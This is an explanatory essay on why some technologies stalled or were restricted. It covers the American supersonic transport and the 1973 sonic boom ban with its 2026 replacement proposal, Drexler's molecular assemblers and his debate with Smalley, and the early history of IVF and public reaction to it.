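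That August the FAA asked manufacturers to design a supersonic transport, or SST, that could fly at Mach 2.2 (2.2 times the speed of sound) or faster and would be at least as economical as the jets already in service. The government offered to pay three quarters of the development costs and expected to recover the money over the planes' working lives. At the end of 1966, after a study involving more than thirty airlines, the FAA chose a Boeing airframe and General Electric engines (Downs, 1967, *U.S. Seeks to Enter the Supersonic Transport Business*). Boeing had designed for Mach 2.7, or 1,786 miles per hour. At that speed the air heats an aircraft's skin to about 500 degrees Fahrenheit, so the plane needed titanium alloys.

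The FAA predicted a market for about 500 SSTs by 1990. Around 1980, after the American project had ended and Concorde had entered service, American planners still thought airlines might buy as many as 300 to 500 of a more advanced supersonic model, although they assumed it could compete only on long routes over water.

### How a sonic boom reaches the ground

An aircraft sends out pressure waves as it flies. Above the speed of sound it outruns these waves, and they merge into shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sharp crack, like the start of a thunderclap. The plane makes this boom throughout its supersonic flight, not only when it passes the speed of sound, so everybody under the route hears one as the plane goes by. The US Department of Defense Noise Working Group's *Sonic Boom* (2024) compares this to dropping objects from a moving vehicle.

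As a rule of thumb, a sonic boom is heard across a strip of ground one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. The boom from an SST cruising at 60,000 feet would therefore be heard across a strip about 60 miles wide. On a 2,500-mile flight across the United States, the strip would cover about 150,000 square miles, though the boom weakens towards the edges. Unlike ordinary jets, which mainly disturb people who live near airports, an SST would disturb people hundreds of miles from one.

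Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the peak rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is 2,117 psf, so a boom of 1.5 psf raises it by less than 0.1 percent. Riding a lift down two or three floors produces a similar change, but a boom produces it almost instantly. Turbulence can halve or double the overpressure, so nobody can guarantee that residents under a route will hear the same boom every day.

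### The Oklahoma City tests of 1964

To find out how much of this noise the public would accept, the FAA exposed Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms between February and July 1964. Aircraft flew over the city eight times a day, in the morning and early afternoon. Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014) reports that the agency had not asked residents or elected officials for permission. Still, it could expect a friendly reception. The city had a large Air Force base nearby, one in four jobs was in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce celebrated the choice with a dinner.

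The National Opinion Research Center in Chicago ran the official survey. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports that interviewers spoke to almost 3,000 adults three times each. The sample covered three distance bands, up to 16 miles from the flight path. Interviewers presented the survey as a general one about life in the area, and most residents brought up the booms before anyone asked about them. The FAA scheduled booms of 1.5 psf and later 2.0 psf, but the measured booms were usually weaker.

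| | February to mid-April | Mid-April to mid-June | Mid-June to late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median overpressure within 8 miles of the path | 1.13 psf | 1.23 psf | 1.60 psf |
| More than a little annoyed | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Felt like complaining | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| Could not accept eight booms a day indefinitely | 9% | 19% | 27% |

Annoyance grew mostly because the booms got stronger. Borsky separated this effect from people getting tired of the booms by comparing groups that heard booms of similar strength at different times. Median overpressure was 1.0 to 1.13 psf for the nearest residents in the first period, the middle band in the second and the most distant band in the third, and 37–38% of each group were annoyed. If months of exposure had mattered much, the last group should have been the most annoyed.

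The FAA emphasised that, at the end, 73% of residents still thought they could live with the booms, but that figure includes people who said only that they "might" accept them. Nearly everyone knew that the flights would stop after July, and nobody had heard a boom at night. But Borsky left out the 29% of residents who thought it improper to complain even when annoyed. They reported less annoyance than the others, so excluding them made the city look less tolerant.

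Attitudes affected the answers more than distance did. At the end, 92% of residents who thought the SST essential and the local booms necessary said they could accept the booms, compared with 57% of those who believed neither. Borsky suggested that better public information could raise acceptance, but people who dislike a noise may also become less willing to call it necessary. The share of SST supporters who considered the local booms necessary fell from about three quarters to 55% as the booms got stronger.

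Complaints greatly understated the annoyance. Fewer than 5% of residents, and about one in twelve of those who were seriously annoyed, called the FAA, and 70% did not know where to call. Even so, the Department of Defense Noise Working Group counts 15,116 formal complaints and 4,629 damage claims. According to Time's *Learning to Love the Boom*, the FAA paid 229 of the claims, for a total of $12,845.32, or about $56 each. Engineers found no significant damage to the test houses, yet around 40% of residents believed the booms had damaged their homes.

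Sonic booms drew more complaints per flight in St. Louis and Chicago than in Oklahoma City. The FAA received about 5,000 complaints after 150 flights over St. Louis in 1961–62 and 7,116 after 49 flights over Chicago in 1965, according to Gizmodo. That is about 33 complaints per flight in St. Louis and 145 in Chicago, compared with 12 in Oklahoma City. Chicago had far more people, so these rates don't measure tolerance directly, but they give no reason to think that Oklahoma City was unusually hostile.

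Years of exposure do not seem to stop people minding booms either. In *Reactions of Residents to Long-Term Sonic Boom Noise Environments*, Fields analysed 1,573 interviews in 14 western communities that had heard booms regularly for many years. Residents still disliked being startled, feeling the house rattle and worrying about damage. They were also more annoyed than people exposed to the same total amount of ordinary aircraft noise.

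If the 73% acceptance rate applied to families, about 48,000 of the roughly 179,000 families in the affected part of Oklahoma City could not have lived with eight booms a day. Most people under a supersonic route would never have flown on the plane, so they had little reason to put up with the booms. A fully supersonic airline industry would also have brought scores of booms a day, including at night, as *Time* pointed out.

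### The end of the American SST and the ban of 1973

The sonic boom provoked organised opposition. *The Great Boomdoggle*, a historian's paper on the campaign, divides it into three phases. Until 1966 the campaign depended largely on the Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg. Then William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, led it through his Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. In 1970 and 1971 a wider Coalition Against the SST took the campaign to Congress. Both the House and the Senate voted against further funding in March 1971, and Boeing never completed a prototype.

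The paper calls the boom the key to this victory. That is a plausible account of how the movement recruited people, but Congress was also deciding whether taxpayers should keep funding an airliner with doubtful commercial prospects. We can't tell from the votes how many members would have opposed the aircraft for its noise alone or its finances alone.

The programme's defenders had promised to limit the noise by flying supersonic only over water, but critics did not believe them. American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* called the promise a fallacy and questioned who would enforce it. The article also quoted a National Academy of Sciences committee that saw no ready prospect of dramatically reducing the boom. If neither a quieter plane nor a lasting restriction was possible, the only way to protect people from the boom was to stop the SST.

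The restriction lasted because the FAA made it law in 1973. Civil aircraft could no longer exceed Mach 1 over the United States without special authorisation, even if no one on the ground could hear a boom. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), its proposal to replace the rule, says the original purpose was to protect the public from booms and that the agency had no objection to speed itself. A speed limit avoided the need to set and enforce a maximum boom level. Researchers in 1973 could not say what level was acceptable, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited to enforce one.

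The FAA tightened the rule in 1978, after people on the coast heard booms from aircraft that were still outside American territory. Sound from a supersonic plane can travel upwards, bend in the upper atmosphere and come down far away. The new rule barred supersonic airliners flying to or from American airports from producing booms that reached American soil.

### What Concorde shows about the effect of the ban

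Concorde helps to show how much the ban mattered, because it could legally fly at full speed over the ocean. British Airways and Air France flew 14 of the aircraft in scheduled service from 1976 to 2003, mainly between New York and London or Paris. Although the busy North Atlantic routes were open to Concorde, only these two airlines bought it, and both belonged to the governments that had paid to develop it.

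Fuel was a large part of the reason. Concorde carried about 100 passengers, and on an Atlantic crossing it burned roughly as much fuel as a Boeing 747 with about four times as many seats. The 747, the first wide-body jet, had entered service in 1970. Boeing expected supersonic jets to take over its passengers, so it designed the 747 to be able to carry freight later. But the 747 suited most travellers better than supersonic jets did, because they cared more about cheap tickets than about saving a few hours.

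Pan American and TWA, two of the most important potential customers for Concorde, gave up their options in January 1973, before the ban took effect in April and the oil shock began in October. The oil shock therefore cannot explain their decision, although expensive oil later made Concorde a much worse business. The ban could have influenced them in advance, because they already knew that supersonic flights over American land were unlikely.

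The British and French governments spent well over £1 billion developing Concorde and never recovered it. British Airways made an operating profit on the planes in later years, but it had paid only a small part of what they cost to develop and build. Permission to fly supersonically between New York and Los Angeles would have opened more routes, and a longer production run would have spread the development cost over more aircraft, but neither would have reduced the fuel burned per seat. *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* treats environmental limits as one part of the economic calculation, along with fuel costs, passenger numbers and route length.

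The failure of the forecast from around 1980 also suggests that economics mattered more than the ban. The forecast took the American boom restrictions into account and still projected that airlines would buy hundreds of supersonic aircraft, but no manufacturer built the advanced model. The ban probably shrank a market that was already too small to pay for the plane.

### From a speed limit to a noise limit

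The ban had a clearer effect on later engineering. A plane with a tenth of Concorde's boom fell under the same prohibition as Concorde, so a manufacturer that paid for a quieter design gained no new routes. A noise limit would have opened those routes to any plane quiet enough to meet it. The choice between a ban and a limit hardly mattered for the aircraft of the 1970s, because any limit low enough to satisfy the quarter of Oklahoma City residents who were unhappy with the booms would also have kept those aircraft subsonic over land.

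According to the Department of Defense Noise Working Group, major research programmes on the effects of booms disappeared after Congress cancelled the SST and Concorde's supersonic flights were confined to the oceans. Some work on quieter aircraft continued with government support. In 2003 engineers flew an F-5E fighter with a reshaped body and confirmed that its shock wave remained less abrupt all the way to the ground. The flight showed that changing an aircraft's shape could soften the boom, though the National Academy committee had seen no ready way to reduce it dramatically.

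NASA's experimental X-59 takes this idea further. Its shape keeps the shock waves produced by different parts of the aircraft from merging into one loud boom. NASA plans to fly it over communities and ask residents what they think of the sound, as the FAA did in Oklahoma City. NASA says no agency had previously collected large-scale data on reactions to booms this quiet.

Boom Supersonic, an American company that wants to build a new airliner, has used a different method called Mach cutoff. On 10 February 2025 its XB-1 test aircraft flew faster than sound without an audible boom at ground level. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air at high altitude, so a plane there can exceed the local speed of sound while flying slower than sound travels near the ground. The shock wave bends as it descends into warmer air, and under the right conditions it turns back upwards before reaching the ground.

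Mach cutoff works only at speeds slightly above the speed of sound. The speed of sound is about 750 miles per hour at sea level and a little under 680 at 30,000 feet, so in still air a plane at that height can fly at only about Mach 1.1 before its boom reaches the ground. At 750 miles per hour, a 2,500-mile flight would take about 3.3 hours, not counting take-off and landing, compared with about 4.5 hours in an ordinary jet and 1.4 in Boeing's SST, had it flown. Mach cutoff would therefore save a useful amount of time, but much less than passengers in the 1960s were told to expect.

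In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set a noise standard instead. The deadline for the repeal was 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the agency did not sign its proposal until 30 June 2026. The proposed rule would let operators fly supersonically over land if they showed that the overpressure at the surface would not exceed 0.11 psf. The median booms near the Oklahoma City flight path were ten to fifteen times as strong.

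The FAA used measurements from NASA flights and Concorde to set the limit at 0.11 psf, the level at which a boom had effectively disappeared, leaving at most a low rumble comparable to background street noise. It still lacked the data to base the limit on how much noise people would tolerate. The proposal would lift the ban on supersonic speed but remain close to a ban on booms. Aircraft using Mach cutoff would benefit immediately, while a low-boom design like the X-59 would gain nothing over land if its softer boom exceeded 0.11 psf. The FAA says it needs more research before it can allow booms above that limit, and the International Civil Aviation Organization does not expect to finish its own low-boom standard until 2031.

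A noise limit is also harder to administer than a speed limit. To use Mach cutoff, an operator has to forecast temperature and wind along the whole route, calculate the highest speed that will be quiet on the ground, and keep the aircraft below it. The FAA would approve the operator's method once instead of authorising each flight. The agency could not estimate the cost to operators, and it estimated that less paperwork would save industry and government only $2.4 million combined. Any larger benefit depends on someone building an airliner that can make money at these speeds.

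Manufacturers cannot get such an airliner certified under this rule alone, because the FAA still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing. It planned to propose them later in 2026 and to finish both rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the agency to allow supersonic flights whose booms do not reach the ground, but the Senate had still not approved it that summer. Before drafting its proposal, the FAA held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations. The public could comment until 17 August, and National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental groups and noise campaigners had already signalled opposition. The 1973 ban remains in force until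 the agency issues a final rule.

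## Nanotechnology and the molecular assemblers that were never built

Nanotechnology takes its name from the nanometre, a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined an industry that worked at this scale. Its basic machine was the assembler, which would build products by joining molecules one at a time, each in a chosen place, and could also build more assemblers. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011), a study of nanotechnology in the United States, reports that Drexler expected endless material abundance, much longer lives through cell repair, and colonies in space.

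Nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since. Governments have spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but mostly on research into materials and devices that have little to do with assemblers.

### What an assembler was meant to do

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients that collide at random in a liquid. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against a chosen spot on the product. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that if the reaction needed energy, the push could supply it. Drexler did not claim that assemblers could make everything that could exist.

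Drexler wanted assemblers to copy themselves because one alone would be far too slow to make anything of useful size. In letters published in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), he estimated that an assembler could work at megahertz frequencies, or roughly a million steps a second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so if each step added one atom, a single assembler would need about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. Making it in an hour would take about 14 trillion assemblers. No factory could build that many one by one, but if every assembler made one copy of itself per round, the number would double each round, and one assembler would become more than 14 trillion after 44 rounds.

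The doubling also made the idea frightening. If assemblers could copy themselves using ordinary matter and nothing stopped them, they would eventually consume everything on Earth. Drexler called the result "grey goo". He thought the technology was inevitable, and he urged governments to prepare for it so that regulation might prevent the disaster.

By 2003 Drexler was proposing a different machine, a desktop nanofactory that would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices of various sizes to assemble small parts into larger ones. It could make more nanofactories, but it contained "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The public still knew the earlier version, in which the replicators moved about freely.

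### How a definition by size took over the name

Drexler made the word nanotechnology famous, but the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for machining surfaces to a precision of less than a nanometre. Other researchers also defined the field by size. Granqvist and Laurila quote a British funding announcement from 1987 that covered manufacture and measurement between 0.1 and 100 nanometres.

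The United States adopted a similar definition for its National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which President Clinton announced in January 2000. Nanotechnology now meant work on structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres. The NNI's *Research Directions II* adds that the work should exploit the unique properties of matter at this scale. Quantum dots, for example, are specks of semiconductor that glow in different colours depending on their size. The definition does not require placing molecules individually or building a machine that copies itself.

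Many existing products and research fields met the definition. By 2006 chip factories were routinely making wires 90 nanometres wide, and manufacturers were putting fine titanium dioxide powder into sunscreens and treating trousers with polymers that resist stains. That year the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, published an inventory of consumer products sold as nanotechnology. Nearly 60% of them were health and fitness products, according to *Discerning Nanotech's Identity* (2006).

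The nanotechnology label soon brought in research funding. The National Science Foundation's first programme for nanoscale research, in 1991, had about $6 million. By 2000 the federal government was spending about $270 million a year on such research, and Clinton asked Congress for about $495 million for 2001. An act of December 2003 authorised another $3.7 billion over four years. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) coordinated the agencies that awarded grants but awarded none itself. A chemist or physicist could therefore keep working with the same agency and describe the work as nanotechnology.

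*What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011) lists a dozen or so older fields that came together under the name "nanotechnology", including surface science, polymer chemistry and molecular electronics. They had their own leaders and histories, and they never merged. Richard Jones, a British physicist who worked in the field and advised a funding agency, says the fields that already had products made the grand promises of the others more believable and gained some of the others' glamour in return. He thinks it is too simple to say that ordinary scientists stole Drexler's word to raise money.

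Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) describes how people brought the meaning of the term closer to present-day work so that nanotechnology could begin to deliver on its fantastic expectations. The promises still mattered after the definition changed. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that politicians who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind and thought they were investing in it. The magazine was sympathetic to Drexler, so its account of what politicians believed needs some caution. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, found a similar ambiguity among enthusiasts, who presented nanotechnology both as a revolution and as a continuation of familiar work.

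These products were intermediate stages only in a loose sense. The mobile phone gave people much of what they had wanted from a wrist radio, but a stain-resistant coating does none of the work of an assembler, so it could not reduce anyone's desire for abundance or long life. Such products did give officials and investors something they could call nanotechnology, which made Drexler's project easier to leave out.

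### The backlash that scientists expected

Drexler had ties to mainstream science and government before he became an outsider. He testified to Congress in 1992. In 1995 Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, gave a keynote speech at a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. According to a Caltech article, he used to call himself "a fan of Eric" and gave Drexler's books to influential people at Rice. As late as 1998, the federal group planning the NNI helped sponsor a forum alongside Foresight's annual conference.

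In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". It brought the fear of self-copying machines to a much larger audience, and people took it seriously because Joy was a prominent technologist. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. Baum reports that Smalley, by then a leading advocate of the NNI, believed such speculation threatened public support for nanotechnology. In September 2001 Smalley had argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible, which would have meant there was no reason to fear them.

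The Foresight Institute says Smalley made the argument to protect government funding. The institute was a party to the dispute, but Jones, who was often critical of Drexler, gives a similar explanation. He writes that fear of the more radical visions gave mainstream scientists a strong reason to say publicly that those visions were impossible. Such a motive would help to explain why Smalley took the argument to the general public, but it wouldn't make his chemistry wrong.

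Genetically modified food was the precedent that worried people most, especially in Europe. Campaigners there had turned much of the public against it, and some of the same organisations then took up nanotechnology and explicitly linked the two. The Canadian group ETC published a critical report, *The Big Down*, in January 2003. In Britain, Prince Charles voiced concerns, and the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. In 2004 the two academies recommended a public debate before opinions became "deeply entrenched or polarised". Jones calls what these institutions feared an "anticipatory backlash".

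Scientists therefore reacted to the public opposition they expected before much of it existed, and their reaction helped push assemblers out of the nanotechnology research programme. Unlike the residents of Oklahoma City, who had heard sonic booms before they judged them, the public had no experience of assemblers, which might never exist.

Fear of a backlash cannot have produced the definition by size. The British had defined the field that way in 1987, American agencies had started informal talks about a common programme in the mid-1990s, and Clinton announced the NNI three months before Joy's essay appeared. But that fear can help explain why scientists who had tolerated or even admired Drexler in the 1990s rejected him so firmly after 2000. The historian W. Patrick McCray of UC Santa Barbara says that the national initiative was never intended to pursue Drexler's version of nanotechnology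 and that Drexler was marginalised for years.

The 2003 research act continued this treatment. The House had passed a version that called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final act called for one on "molecular self-assembly" instead. In self-assembly, molecules form a structure by themselves as they move about, as water does when it freezes into ice crystals. Manufacturers already used this process every day, so Congress had replaced a difficult question with one that scientists could easily answer. Drexler and Smalley had their last public argument two days before the president signed the act.

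### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published the exchange on 1 December 2003. It began with an open letter in which Drexler answered the two objections in Smalley's *Scientific American* article. Smalley had assumed that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom involved in a reaction. His "fat fingers" objection was that the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so too few of them would fit in the space where the reaction happens. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

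Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already held in place by their bonds to one another. Living cells carry out precise chemistry without picking up single atoms. Their enzymes are proteins that bring about particular reactions, and their ribosomes build proteins by linking amino acids in a set order.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the assembler would get its enzymes, how it would replace damaged ones and how it would correct errors. Above all, he said, enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. Living things can make wood, flesh and bone, but they cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, and modern technology depends on such materials. An assembler that worked in water could therefore make only a very limited range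 of products, while one that worked without water would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler's second letter rejected this choice. He had mentioned enzymes only to show that fingers were unnecessary, and his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. They would use what he called machine-phase chemistry, in which conveyors and positioning devices bring molecules together, as random motion in a liquid does in ordinary chemistry. Controlling which molecules meet, and where, would prevent most unwanted reactions. Engineers would deal with errors and broken parts by adding spare capacity, as they do in any factory. In the route he described, researchers would first use self-assembly to build simple molecular machines in liquid, then use those to gain some control over the position of molecules, and then build better machines with them.

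Smalley doubted that controlling the molecules' positions was enough. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want, because all the nearby atoms have to move in a particular way as the bonds change. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way. He argued that guiding the atoms properly would take something like an enzyme, which needs a liquid to work in.

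Smalley's claim that controlled chemical synthesis needs water was too strong. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) gives several examples of biological molecules working in conditions far outside those of a living cell. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse the claim about water. Smalley's objection about the short list of reactions was much better. Drexler answered it with calculations and a general argument about position, but he needed a set of reactions that somebody had carried out this way in a laboratory. Smalley also had no experiments showing that the list was short.

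Smalley and Drexler each thought the other's way of talking would turn the public against nanotechnology. Smalley ended the last letter of their exchange by describing a talk he had given to about 700 pupils in the Houston area. The pupils had written essays beforehand, and he had read the best thirty. Nearly half assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler had warned that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would expose scientists to a "destructive backlash".

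Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazine helped create the controversy it reported. Scientists were uncertain about many separate questions, such as which reactions would work, how fast and with how many errors. The point-counterpoint format reduced these to two opposed positions, each with a famous spokesman. A reader could easily come away thinking that assemblers were either imminent or impossible, though the evidence supported neither view. Kaplan and Radin conclude that such coverage influenced both policy and research agendas.

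### What the National Research Council found in 2006

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, carried out the study that Congress had ordered. It quickly answered the question in the act, concluding that molecular self-assembly was feasible for making materials and moderately complex devices. The committee then chose to consider the harder question of whether factories could build large, complex products with molecular precision.

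Errors were a central difficulty. If each step fails with probability p, the chance that a product of n parts has no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one error in a million steps, a product of a million parts comes out perfect about 37% of the time. A product of ten million parts comes out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts, and even a speck of dust contains far more than ten million atoms. Simple self-assembly cannot correct its mistakes, but error correction is possible in cells and factories, for example by removing bad parts before the next stage. The arithmetic therefore does not rule out Drexler's machines, but they would have to make very few errors while working fast and wasting little energy.

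The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but found them hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas experimentally. Researchers could model the tools he needed on computers but could not yet make them. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency such systems would eventually reach. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

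The committee compared Drexler's work to Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, and to recent studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The Foresight Institute welcomed the finding in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The finding was more favourable than Smalley's verdict, but it still left Drexler without a research programme.

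### Exclusion or technical difficulty

One explanation for why no one built a molecular assembler is that scientists and officials shut the idea out by using the name "nanotechnology" for other work, funding that work instead, and declaring assemblers impossible before anyone had tested the idea. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) lists nanotechnology as a plausible case of people resisting a technology because of its dangers, though the group has not investigated it. The other explanation is that an assembler was too hard to build.

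The exclusion was real, but it mostly concerned one country's research programme and the use of one word. Drexler himself wrote in 2003 that work in protein engineering, computational chemistry and other funded fields counted as progress towards molecular manufacturing, though he complained that nobody was coordinating it. He also argued that a country that failed to develop the technology would be disarming unilaterally, which gave every rival of the United States a strong reason to try. None has built even a crude assembler, and neither has Zyvex, a company founded in 1997 to pursue the idea, with links to the Foresight Institute.

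Experiments also suggest that the work is very hard. In 1989 the physicist Don Eigler spelled out "IBM" with 35 atoms, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument whose fine tip can move atoms on a surface. Jones reports that researchers found it difficult to go beyond this apparent first step towards building things atom by atom. Such structures hold together weakly and survive only at extremely low temperatures. By 2004 an Australian group could place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, which is much more stable, but the process was slow and needed an almost perfect surface.

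Technical difficulty therefore better explains why no assembler exists in 2026. Even a well-funded programme in 2000 would have started without the necessary tools and with several stages to go. Exclusion better explains why researchers did so few of the experiments that could have shown whether Smalley's list of reactions was as short as he claimed. Nuclear engineers had built plants whose rising costs they could study, but nobody made a serious, large-scale attempt at an assembler, so we can't know how much faster one would have gone. Forecasters who trusted the enthusiasts still did badly. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease.

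The first stage of Drexler's route has gone much better. The first chapter of *Engines of Creation* opens with a quotation calling protein engineering the first major step towards a general ability to engineer molecules. In November 2003, days before the exchange with Smalley appeared, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported a computer-designed protein with a shape not known in nature. In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine based on a designed protein particle. Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and the other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for an AI system that predicts a protein's folded shape.

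Researchers now build with DNA too, choosing the sequences of the strands so that they pair up and fold into a planned shape. DNA origami, a method Paul Rothemund published in 2006, uses a couple of hundred short strands to fold one long one. Others have since used it to make boxes that open and small moving arms. Jones wrote in 2011 that DNA nanotechnology was elegant but had no imminent applications, and most of its uses are still in research.

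Designed proteins and DNA structures generally assemble themselves in water, without a machine to place each part, and they are very different from steel or silicon. So far they remain close to the limits Smalley described. They might still become the tools for Drexler's next stage, but most of their designers are trying to make medicines, enzymes and sensors.

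## Human embryos, from test-tube babies to gene editing

With in vitro fertilisation, or IVF, clinicians join an egg and a sperm in a laboratory dish and place the embryo in a woman's uterus a few days later. In 1923, 46 years before anyone convincingly fertilised a human egg this way, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined the much more radical "ectogenesis", the growth of children entirely outside the body. In *Daedalus*, a paper he read to a Cambridge society, a student living in the future describes its history. The first such child arrives in 1951, and by the student's time women give birth to fewer than 30% of English children. Only a small, selected group of men and women are the genetic parents of the next generation.

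Aldous Huxley made the idea notorious in his novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which a state hatchery grows embryos in bottles and treats them chemically to suit the work they will do as adults. Both writers imagined an endpoint in which children were made to specification in the laboratory. Haldane also predicted how the public would respond. He thought a biological invention tends to "begin as a perversion and end as a ritual".

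### Why the Medical Research Council refused to pay for IVF

Robert Edwards, the physiologist who did most to develop human IVF, met opposition early. In the early 1960s the director of the National Institute for Medical Research in London banned work on human IVF there, according to the biographical article *Robert Edwards*. By 1963 Edwards had moved to Cambridge. In a 1965 paper he proposed a research programme focused much more on detecting genetic disease than on treating infertility. In 1968 he and a student, Richard Gardner, showed in rabbits that it was possible to identify an embryo's sex before transferring it.

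In 1971 Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, applied to Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) for long-term support, and the MRC turned them down. *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (Johnson, Franklin and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the decision from the archives and shows that the MRC was more sympathetic than the usual account suggests. It had first invited the two men to join its new Clinical Research Centre, but they preferred a grant at Cambridge, which meant competing with every other applicant.

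The referees then questioned whether Cambridge had suitable clinical facilities and argued that limiting population growth mattered more than treating infertility. They regarded IVF as an experiment on women rather than a possible treatment, so they demanded stronger evidence of safety. They feared fatal abnormalities in the babies and wanted studies in primates first. They also disliked how often Edwards and Steptoe appeared in the media.

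The view about population was also common outside the MRC. *Women Do Not Want Test-Tube Babies*, a New Zealand newspaper report from 1966, found women in Christchurch who thought Edwards should work on birth control instead. Other scientists doubted that the method would work. A former colleague recalls in *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)* that an eminent Cambridge professor saw Edwards's photographs of human embryos at a congress in 1974 and said they were all dead.

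Refusing to fund research restricts it much less than banning it, and Edwards and Steptoe continued with private funds. Louise Brown was born in Oldham on 25 July 1978. The MRC kept to its policy for eight years, then quickly became an enthusiastic supporter after the birth of just two healthy babies. Two babies could hardly settle the referees' question about abnormalities. Even if 30% of IVF babies had been severely abnormal, the chance that the first two would both be healthy would have been 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

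### How a healthy baby changed opinion

In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Gallup asked about IVF on 4–7 August 1978, less than two weeks after Louise Brown's birth. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 93% of Americans had heard of the baby, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. 53% said they would use IVF themselves if they could not otherwise have a child.

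The two polls may exaggerate the change because they asked different questions. Gallup offered people a reason on each side, that IVF was "not natural" or that it would let childless couples have a baby, while Harris asked about God's will. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against designer babies, argues that the public greeted IVF with joy from the start, and that people who face opposition to cloning and designer babies are now rewriting that history. It has a point about the public, because nobody measured earlier opinions well. The hostility of funders, churches and many scientists is much better documented, and so is the MRC's sudden reversal.

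Before the birth in 1978, people judging IVF had to imagine both the child and how society would use the method, but afterwards they could see a healthy girl and a couple who had wanted her for years. Dow (2018), in *'Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby'*, collected more than 140 British newspaper articles on the pregnancy and birth. The newspapers presented Lesley Brown as a shy, determined housewife and John, a railway lorry driver, as her devoted husband. They treated IVF simply as a way for an ordinary married couple to have a baby, with little discussion of the moral status of embryos or of new kinds of family.

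Some of this coverage was meant to persuade. The Browns had sold their story to the publisher of the *Daily Mail*, which had good reason to present it as a happy one. When Louise was six weeks old, British television broadcast a documentary whose producer wanted to convince viewers that IVF was morally acceptable, according to Dow's *Looking into the Test Tube* (2019). Newspaper articles show what coverage was available to readers, but not how much it changed their minds.

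The failures were much less visible. Up to 282 women had gone through 457 treatment cycles with keyhole surgery, and only two of them had healthy babies. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* points out that the 1971 grant application had named preventing inherited disorders as one of its two core objectives. But the public came to know IVF as a treatment for infertility, and could approve of it without deciding whether anyone should choose between embryos.

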